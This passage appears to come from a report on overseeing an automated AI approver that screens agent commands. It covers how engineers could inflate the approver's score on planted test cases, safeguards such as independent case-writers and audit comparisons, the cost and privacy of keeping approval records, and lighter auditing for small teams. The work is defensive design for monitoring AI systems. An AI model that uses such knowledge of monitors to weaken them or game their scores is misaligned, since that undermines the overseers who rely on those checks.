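People who have to meet a target tend to find the easiest way to meet it. Laboratories commonly report the share of results that their software releases automatically, and *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* gives monthly figures. A laboratory can raise this share by relaxing the software's limits. Similarly, an engineer could raise an approver's score on planted cases by writing its prompt around those cases, or avoid complaints about referrals by discouraging it from answering "cannot tell".

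The owner can make this harder by having one group write the planted cases and another adjust the approver, and by fixing the thresholds before seeing the results. The owner can also check the score against the audits. If misses on the planted cases fall from 34 to 10 but auditors find as many bad approvals as before, the score no longer means much. This comparison takes months because auditors find few bad approvals, and an organisation under pressure may not wait.

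### If records are expensive and intrusive

Storage costs the least. At 20 kilobytes a record, 25,000 records a day come to about 90 gigabytes in six months. Staff time costs much more. Jin and colleagues' software cut the time to validate one group of hepatitis B tests from 452 hours to 275, but people spent 240 of those 275 hours reading 3,000 reports. Even so, paying one auditor costs much less than manual approval, which would take 69 hours of work a day at ten seconds a request.

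Privacy is harder to deal with. The records contain users' messages, and perhaps passwords and private code. A colleague might read these, or an attacker might steal them. Codex has a setting for whether its exported logs include users' prompts. Leaving the prompts out protects users but makes many approvals impossible to audit.

One compromise is to keep the command, verdict and quotation for six months but delete the full request after 30 days. Software can remove passwords before storing anything, and the owner can limit who reads the records and log each time someone does. After 30 days, an auditor could still search for "cancel my job" but could no longer replay those requests or read the rest of the conversation, so some old misses would stay undiscovered.

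A team with 50 requests a day can't justify a full-time auditor. It could still run the planted pairs on each new version, review its permission rules every month and have someone read a few approvals each week. It would depend on the vendor to find rare mistakes. The vendor receives requests from many such teams and could publish the approver's planted-case results with every update.
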